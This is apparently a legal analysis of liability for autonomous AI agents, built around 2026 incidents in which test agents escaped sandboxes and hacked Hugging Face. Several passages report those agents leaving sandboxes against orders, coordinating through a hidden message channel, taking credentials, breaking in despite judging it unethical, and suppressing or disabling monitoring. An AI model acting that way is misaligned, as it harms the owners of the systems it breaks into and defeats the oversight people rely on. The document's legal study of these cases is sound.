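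Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known what its agents might do. Figures from Anthropic's July review support this view. The review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, repeating the same number of runs with nothing changed would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one more.

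Still, knowing that something will probably go wrong somewhere is different from knowingly entering a particular company's computers. A builder may know that workers sometimes die on large projects, but courts do not treat the builder as a knowing killer when one does. Kajunju's argument would be most persuasive against a developer that kept running a test it knew was leaking, but Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review.

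### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In August 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, then sued in November 2025 under the hacking law, which also allows civil claims. A trial judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026.

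The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lifted that order on 4 August. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read the word as meaning a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". They reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, because the user's browser made the requests. They also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

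The court limited its decision to the facts before it, which included a user giving directions, so the decision does not establish immunity for developers. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". OpenAI's agents had no user directing them, and they ran on OpenAI's own systems. Ropes & Gray expects that the result might differ for an agent that communicates directly with someone else's servers.

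If the agent is only a tool, then legally either the company running it accessed the system or nobody did. I expect prosecutors to argue that the company did, and they would have a reasonable case. They would still have to prove intent, and the Amazon ruling doesn't help them do that. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, an August 2026 summary of the legal questions, reports law firms' advice that no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program intrudes without a human directing it.

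### Finding the guilty person in a company

US federal law makes it fairly easy to convict a company of a crime. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, companies have been liable for crimes that their employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee is junior or broke company rules. But the company's guilt normally depends on a human having committed the act with the required state of mind.

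That is why Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "AI agent" matters so much. An employee's intent can be attributed to the company, but a program's cannot, at least under current doctrine. The standard American summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an AI agent meant to do something, its intention would be hard to attribute to the company.

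Prosecutors could try to combine what different employees knew. A federal appeals court allowed this in 1987, in a case about a bank's failure to report large cash transactions. The approach would be useful against OpenAI, whose on-call staff knew about the message board while the leaders handling the July response did not. But courts have been much more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind to establish intent, and their combined knowledge would not show that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face.

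Prosecutors could also use the innocent-agent doctrine. A person who uses somebody blameless to commit a crime, such as a child or a courier who doesn't know what is in the package, is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. Federal law applies the same principle to anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be an offence if they performed it directly. A fraudster who tells an AI agent to steal passwords is therefore as liable as one who steals them personally. The doctrine attributes the act to the person behind it, but that person must already have the guilty mind. It cannot supply criminal intent when a company's staff told an agent to solve a test and left it running unattended.

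### A shopping program in Switzerland and a test car in Arizona

Prosecutors have dealt before with machines that acted without detailed instructions. In 2014 the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program called the Random Darknet Shopper a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin. The program bought random goods from a hidden online market and had them posted to a gallery in St. Gallen. Its purchases included ecstasy pills and a scan of a Hungarian passport. Prosecutors seized the work in January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed.

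They dropped the case about three months later and returned everything except the pills. According to the artists, the prosecutor accepted that showing the drugs was a reasonable way to provoke public debate. The decision therefore rested on the value of the exhibition and did not establish that no one is criminally liable for random purchases. The artists would have had some difficulty arguing that they lacked intent. Under Swiss law a person acts intentionally if they consider an outcome possible and accept it, and anyone who sets a program to buy at random from a market full of drugs has presumably considered that it may buy some.

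That threshold is lower than the one in the American hacking law, and it would make a developer's acceptance of known risks more important. The investigation was also unusually easy, because the owners had put their names on the project and the evidence was on display in a gallery.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal safety investigators separately examined Uber's practices.

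Vasquez was an operator, and the case shows how readily prosecutors charge the person nearest the machine. Without an operator, the most obvious defendant is missing, but Uber's case gives little reason to think that prosecutors would charge the company instead. Liability also depends on the offence. Arizona's homicide law covers deaths caused by criminal negligence, meaning a gross failure to notice a serious risk, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Vasquez meant any harm. The federal hacking law has no equivalent for someone who negligently lets an agent break in. Carelessness that could be prosecuted if an agent killed someone would therefore not be a crime if the agent only stole data.

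### The British Computer Misuse Act

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has the same problem. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to do something with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intention need not concern any particular computer, so prosecutors could use the section against someone who releases an agent to break into any computer it finds. But a developer who believes that its agent is confined to a test lacks both the intention and the knowledge.

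Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, as it is in the American offence of reckless damage, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, also requires this knowledge. It covers acts that cause or risk serious damage to, for example, human welfare or national security, and carries a life sentence in the worst cases.

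British law has a model for convicting a company without first finding a guilty employee. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation commits a crime if the way it manages its activities causes a death and grossly breaches its duty of care, and senior management's failings are a substantial part of the breach. A similar offence for dangerous AI testing would address most of the gaps described above. But it would be a new law, which weakens the claim that existing criminal law is enough.

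### What the Justice Department has done so far

Federal officials have shown little interest in testing how far the hacking law reaches. At a congressional hearing in mid-September 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel called autonomous attacks "the new frontier". But he told Hawley that the bureau needed to pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, Tucker reports. That standard is narrower than the Act, under which the reason for building a model doesn't matter if someone later deliberately uses it to break in. It would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, based on everything publicly known about their tests.

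Attorney General Todd Blanche was more open to criminal investigations, saying the department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke criminal law. The former prosecutors disagree about whether that might lead to charges. Zweiback thinks the department would have to consider making an example of a company whose agent escaped and caused substantial damage. Raj thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the break-ins. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not be looking at a charge under the current hacking law. The law's wording supports Raj and Bailey. Zweiback's point is mostly about whether prosecutors should use their discretion to bring charges, which they have only once they can prove an offence.

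The FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face case in July, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, and by 24 September it had announced no investigation of any of the companies. The inquiries made public since then are of other kinds. Duball describes California's subpoena to OpenAI and reports of a growing probe of several developers by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. In early December, there was still no public sign of a criminal inquiry.

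That silence is weak evidence, since grand juries meet in secret and the FBI seldom confirms what it is investigating. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they have until July 2031 in the Hugging Face case.

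## The case for the civil courts: making developers and deployers answer for their agents

A victim who sues for compensation doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to break in. In most civil claims it is enough to show that a company was careless, and in some even a careful company has to pay. Supporters of civil liability argue that whoever builds or runs an agent is best placed to prevent the harm and should pay for it, even when the agent chose the harmful action itself.

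The argument is mainly economic. OpenAI chose the model, the tools, the sandbox and how closely to watch its agents, while Hugging Face had no control over how OpenAI tested them. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it. A company that expects to pay will look for cheap precautions itself, so legislatures don't have to list them in advance. The California Attorney General similarly argues in the state's complaint against OpenAI that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

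Civil courts also investigate, although the parties gather the evidence. Once a judge lets a claim go ahead, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In California, a claimant can sue people it cannot yet name. The state's complaint lists "DOES 1-100" alongside OpenAI so that defendants can be added as evidence turns up.

### Negligence

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was the actual and proximate cause of the injury, and that damage followed. A breach is the actual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The proximate cause requirement excludes harm that was too remote or too hard to foresee.

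Suppose the hinge supplier lost $40,000 in orders that weekend, paid an engineer $5,000 to restore its system, and now sues both the furniture maker and the model's developer. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for reasonable care, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If a cap on repeat orders costs $300 and an unattended agent has a 2% chance of causing a $45,000 loss, then P × L is $900 and the furniture maker should have paid for the cap. The calculation is rarely this simple in real cases, and nobody has good figures for P.

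The supplier has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not that anyone imagined 400,000 requests. A sensible buyer might expect an unattended agent to repeat an order. A negligence claim is therefore strongest against a company that saw warnings and carried on. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July is good evidence of carelessness, though it may not be evidence of intent.

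The supplier would have a harder case against the developer of the hinge agent's model. It would have to say what a reasonable developer would have done differently in training, and show that this would have prevented the outage. Experts disagree about how to train a model to stop retrying at the right moment, and there is no established professional standard.

The type of loss is also a problem, because American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and nothing was physically damaged. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. The supplier's lost orders look similar. The supplier could argue that the outage damaged its system, or sue the furniture maker for breaking the website's terms of use, but it has no contract with the developer.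 The other customers who couldn't buy hinges that weekend would probably recover nothing from anyone.

### Product liability

Since the 1960s, American courts have held manufacturers liable for some defective products even when the manufacturer took every care. The claimant must show that the defendant supplied the product in the course of business, that it was already defective when supplied, and that the defect caused the injury. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning.

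Claims about design suit AI agents best, since every copy of a model is the same. California's rule for these claims is unusually generous to claimants. Under a 1978 decision of the state's Supreme Court, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help someone who cannot inspect the model. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers. Design claims are strongest when an agent causes physical injury, for example by running a household heater in a way that starts a fire.

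Claimants are already using this law in cases about chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit alleging negligence, design defect and failure to warn. Florida's June 2026 case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes negligence and strict liability among its ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

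It is still unsettled in much of the United States whether software is a product, because courts have often treated it as a service or a set of ideas. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations.

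The hinge supplier could argue that the developer should have built in a limit on repeat purchases, or warned customers that the model treats every error as a failed order. But product liability mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, so the supplier would again have trouble recovering its losses from the lost orders. Hugging Face would have a more basic difficulty, because the agents that attacked it ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had not yet put on sale.

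### Agency and vicarious liability

An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. The claimant must prove the employment, the employee's wrong and its connection with the job. If courts treated AI agents like employees, the furniture maker would have little defence, because the agent's job was to buy hinges. An employer is usually liable even if the employee disobeyed an instruction, which would matter for agents that leave a sandbox against orders.

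Vicarious liability, however, makes one legal person liable for another's wrong, and an AI agent is not a legal person. It owes nobody a duty of care, so it has no liability to pass on. In practice, claimants again have to look for a human at fault. If the purchasing clerk was careless in leaving the agent unattended, the furniture maker is vicariously liable for the clerk. Likewise, if OpenAI's on-call staff were negligent in advising against stopping the run in June, OpenAI would be liable for them.

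This may matter little in simple disputes, as a small Canadian case shows. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer, Jake Moffatt, about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that it was not responsible. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Vicarious liability would have produced the same result, but the tribunal relied on the company's own negligence.

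Contract law depends less on human involvement. Under a uniform act of 1999, which almost every American state has adopted, two parties can form a contract through "electronic agents" even if no human on either side reviewed it. The furniture maker may therefore owe the supplier for all the hinges, subject to the usual rules on mistake.

### Strict liability for animals and dangerous activities

Anyone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was secure. The same rule applies to a few activities, such as blasting. The claimant has to prove only that the defendant kept the animal or carried on the activity, and that the injury came from the danger that makes it exceptional. Under the current Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity falls under this rule if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm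 even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

Testing hacking agents with their safeguards removed is the best candidate so far for strict liability, because few companies do it and the agents are meant to break into computers. The claimant would not need to prove which precaution OpenAI missed or what its on-call staff understood on 27 June.

Even so, the fit is poor. Stolen credentials and copied databases are not physical harm. A court might also conclude that ordinary care would have prevented the harm, since a sandbox with no internet access would have contained the agents. The claim would then be one for negligence.

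The hinge agent plainly fails the test, because businesses use agents like it every day. The rules for pets are a closer match. An owner is strictly liable for a dog that the owner knows, or should know, to be dangerous. If the agent had already flooded another supplier in May, and the furniture maker knew, the supplier could argue that the furniture maker should be strictly liable in the same way. The rule for cattle may fit even better when an agent strays into other people's systems. At common law, a farmer whose cows stray onto a neighbour's land must pay for the damage, and the neighbour doesn't have to prove that the farmer was careless or the cows vicious. But no American court is known to have applied any of these rules to an AI agent.

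### California Civil Code section 1714.46

A developer might answer all these claims by arguing that the AI acted independently and that no company is to blame. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred that defence since 1 January 2026. The governor signed the bill that created it, AB 316, in October 2025. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

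The statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Its definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That definition covers both the hinge agent and OpenAI's test agents.

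The section removes a defence but does not create a new right to sue. The supplier still has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, or the elements of whichever other claim it brings. Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that someone else was at fault. Senators added clarifications on these points in September 2025, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. The furniture maker could argue that the supplier's own misleading error messages contributed to the outage. If a jury put 20% of the blame on the supplier, its $45,000 would fall to $36,000.

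Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and its narrowness may cause some trouble. A defendant cannot argue that the agent caused the harm on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Both arguments can rest on the same evidence, so judges will have to distinguish between them.

### LASST's suit over Hugging Face

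Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that the agents did not attack, filed the first lawsuit over the July attack to rely on the section. It sued OpenAI's company and its controlling foundation in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents used the hidden message channel and about 700 of them took part in the attack, which may explain why published estimates of the number of agents differ so much.

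LASST's main allegation is that OpenAI broke California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems or causing others to enter them, taking or using data without permission, and introducing a "computer contaminant", which roughly means malicious code.

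That law lets the owner of a computer sue for damages. LASST doesn't own the computers, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. It also alleges that OpenAI's practices are unfair in themselves, because the company makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, notes that LASST alludes, as evidence, to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

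A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, provided the time was not spent preparing for the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work and cost it nothing extra.

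The word "knowingly" is probably the greater obstacle. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", the latter meaning that they deliberately avoided confirming what they strongly suspected. It points out that OpenAI had switched off the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking, and it quotes agents that described their own conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". But the agents' reasoning is not evidence of what any employee knew at the time.

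Section 1714.46 may not help LASST past this point. OpenAI can argue that it is only denying that any of its people knew, not blaming its agents, and the claimant must prove knowledge. The section also concerns harm "to the plaintiff", whereas LASST's own loss is staff time. A judge could read the section broadly, given its purpose, but LASST needs that reading more than Hugging Face would.

LASST is asking for its legal fees, but not for damages, and for court orders that forbid OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. The hacking law already forbids this, so the main practical change would be that OpenAI could be punished for contempt of court the next time. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. OpenAI calls the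 suit "completely without merit".

A lawsuit by Hugging Face could have avoided the problems of standing and harm to the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny reports that Whitmer called the company "the obvious potential plaintiff" and attributed its inaction to "structural reasons". OpenAI is one of Hugging Face's customers and has since given it access to restricted models for security work, so Hugging Face might lose more by suing than it could win. California's hacking law gives it three years to sue. Civil courts cannot investigate until somebody sues, and victims who depend on AI companies may prefer not to.

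### The Attorney General's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without showing a loss of his own. The suit he filed on 16 November 2026 brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials stop unreasonable interference with rights the public shares.

Bonta's argument barely depends on what the agents decided. In the complaint, Bonta dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he argues, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says the company misled the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring. If a company knowingly makes a false promise about safety, people are responsible for the deception, and nobody has to decide whether an agent can commit a wrong.

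The state relies on a pattern of incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier cases at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

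The state wants civil penalties as well as an injunction and the return of money and profits. The total penalty would depend on how a judge counted violations. At $2,500 per violation, counting about 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants would bring the total to $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting every user who saw a misleading promise could bring it to billions of dollars.

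Public nuisance may give the state its most powerful remedy, because a court can order a defendant to remove the danger at its own expense. California used the doctrine against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after an appeals court found they had promoted the paint for homes knowing it was hazardous. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of opioids. OpenAI could make a similar argument, since its agents attacked particular companies and websites and most of the danger to the wider public has not materialised.

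In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its technical report, the independent review it commissioned, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations. The comparison with other labs is unlikely to be a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, even though hardly any owners supplied them, because a whole industry can be careless at once. Evidence that every major lab had identified the problem might even help the state show that it was foreseeable.

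Neither suit had led to a publicly reported ruling by early December 2026. On 12 November, a third case followed LASST's approach. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits, with Whitmer among their lawyers, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They too cite the July escape and ask for an injunction.

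### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European legislators have settled several points that American courts still argue about. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

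The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and if it is based outside the EU, claimants can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity.

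Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes, so European developers cannot avoid liability by citing an agent's autonomy either.

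Suppose a family asks an agent to tidy up a home computer, and it deletes twenty years of photographs. The family has no idea why. Once it has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, it can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The directive also eases the burden of proof through several presumptions, which the developer can rebut:

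- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- The court presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that what it cannot fully prove is likely.

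A developer that withholds the activity log therefore risks losing on whether the agent was defective. This considerably helps consumers, who could never afford to reconstruct an agent's behaviour themselves.

The directive does much less for the victims of the 2026 incidents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Purely financial loss is excluded, as are property and data used only for business, so the hinge supplier and Hugging Face would get nothing. An experimental model may also fall outside the directive if the developer has neither sold it nor put it into service in the EU. In most member states, developers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although each published incident makes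 that harder to prove.

A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims, including those brought by businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Unless it has a contract, a European company whose systems go down because of someone else's agent now has to rely on its own country's negligence law.

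### Do autonomous acts need new doctrine?

Legal scholars were debating AI autonomy well before the first break-ins by agents. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that existing legal principles are adequate. The law already holds people to objective standards when courts can't or won't examine their intentions. Ayres and Balkin would apply such standards to the people and companies that use AI, so that nobody could lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program.

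David Vladeck disagrees about the hardest cases. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), he accepts that ordinary liability works when humans direct a machine or a fault in it explains the accident. But if a driverless car one day crashed and no one could say why, he would hold its manufacturers strictly liable so that a blameless victim did not bear the cost. Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and let courts add punitive damages when a modest accident shows that a company was risking a disaster too large to insure or compensate.

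Ryan Abbott, by contrast, argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that once a machine is safer than the person it replaces, courts should judge its acts by the standard of negligence, as they would the person's. Otherwise the law would penalise companies for switching to the safer option. His argument would protect a purchasing agent that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk, but it doesn't help OpenAI, whose test agents were not replacing anybody.

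The 2026 incidents support Ayres and Balkin more than Vladeck. People at OpenAI decided to remove safeguards, missed the significance of the message board and restarted the tests, and a court can examine that conduct without a theory of machine agency. Claimants' worst problems are the rules on financial loss and the limits on who can sue, which would be the same if a human had written every line of the program. Vladeck's case would be stronger if an agent did serious harm after its developer and deployer had both taken every sensible precaution.

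### Would strict liability discourage testing?

Tests such as ExploitGym are meant to find out what a model can do before its release. If a company had to pay for every escape however careful it was, it might run fewer tests and release models it understood less well. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains why. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for accidents, so it has no reason to limit how much of a risky activity it does. Under strict liability, it pays for all of them, so it does less. Doing less is an advantage if the activity benefits only the company, but safety tests also benefit people who don't pay for them.

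How much strict liability would discourage testing depends on how much harm escapes do. In July, Anthropic found about one incident per 47,000 runs. At that rate, strict liability would add about $21 to the cost of a run if each incident caused $1 million of damage, a figure chosen only for illustration. No serious developer would give up testing to save that. At $1 billion per incident, it would add about $21,000 and many tests would stop, but most people would probably want tests that dangerous to stop until the sandbox was better. Skipping a test also wouldn't remove the liability, because the company would be liable for what the untested model did after release. Legislators who still worried about lost tests could subsidise them, which would be fairer than making victims bear the losses.

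Liability may discourage candour more than testing. LASST built much of its complaint from OpenAI's technical report and the independent review published the same day, and lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed. Under negligence, a frank account of what the staff missed is evidence of fault. Strict liability reduces that danger because the company pays whether or not it was careless, but it pays only once the victim knows whose agent it was. The company's cheapest course is then to say nothing, because the victim may never notice the break-in.

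## The case for regulators: duties to report and powers to demand answers

Some legislators have tried to stop AI companies from keeping quiet about break-ins by requiring them to report incidents, with possible penalties if they don't. People who would put regulators in charge want a permanent public authority that can receive these reports, demand more information when a report lacks detail, and order a company to change how it works.

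Such an authority can act without waiting for a victim to notice a break-in and sue. It can also compare companies. OpenAI staff saw forbidden internet access during tests in late May. If a regulator had heard about it then and asked other developers to check their own tests, Anthropic might have searched its records two months earlier.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives a more general reason. AI companies know far more than governments about their models and the risks, and may not want to disclose serious failures. Reports of real incidents would narrow that gap and help settle disagreements about how dangerous the models are.

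### What developers must report in the EU

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The EU AI Act's strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this group. Since August 2025, developers of models in this group have had to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

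DLA Piper (2025) quotes the EU's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list resembles the OECD's but has a higher threshold. The hinge supplier's lost weekend counts as an incident under the OECD's definition, but probably not as a serious incident under the EU's.

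"Without undue delay" is vague, so the European Commission's Code of Practice for these models adds deadlines. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

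The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. An analysis of the cause can follow, and it must describe the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, which is much of what an investigator would want. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep its records for at least five years.

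Signatories also have to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media, and tell outsiders how to report one. The Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that, in the Commission's view, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

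Under the Code, companies are expected to report near misses only as background to a serious incident that has already happened. This leaves a gap where an early warning would have been most useful. When OpenAI's agents used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May, apparently without doing serious harm, nothing in the Code clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone until July.

### From a request for information to a fine

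The AI Office could only ask for cooperation until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers.

The office starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. It can demand technical documents, reports on the model and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is following the rules. This is probably the most useful power for investigating a past incident, because the request can cover what staff knew and did as well as how the model works.

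The office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are not enough, or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host it, among other things. Evaluators can get any access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had six days at OpenAI and a scope that OpenAI had set.

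Under Article 93, the office can then order a company to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to withdraw a model from the EU market. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for refusing information or access. Christoph gives 1% for those failures, but that figure comes from a different article, on misleading national authorities. Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a company for breaking the rules negligently, so the Commission doesn't have to show that anyone intended a break-in.

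The Commission can use its investigative powers without opening formal proceedings, which it opens when it is considering a fine. Before imposing a fine, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart that period. In an urgent case, it can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings.

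### The separate duty for high-risk systems

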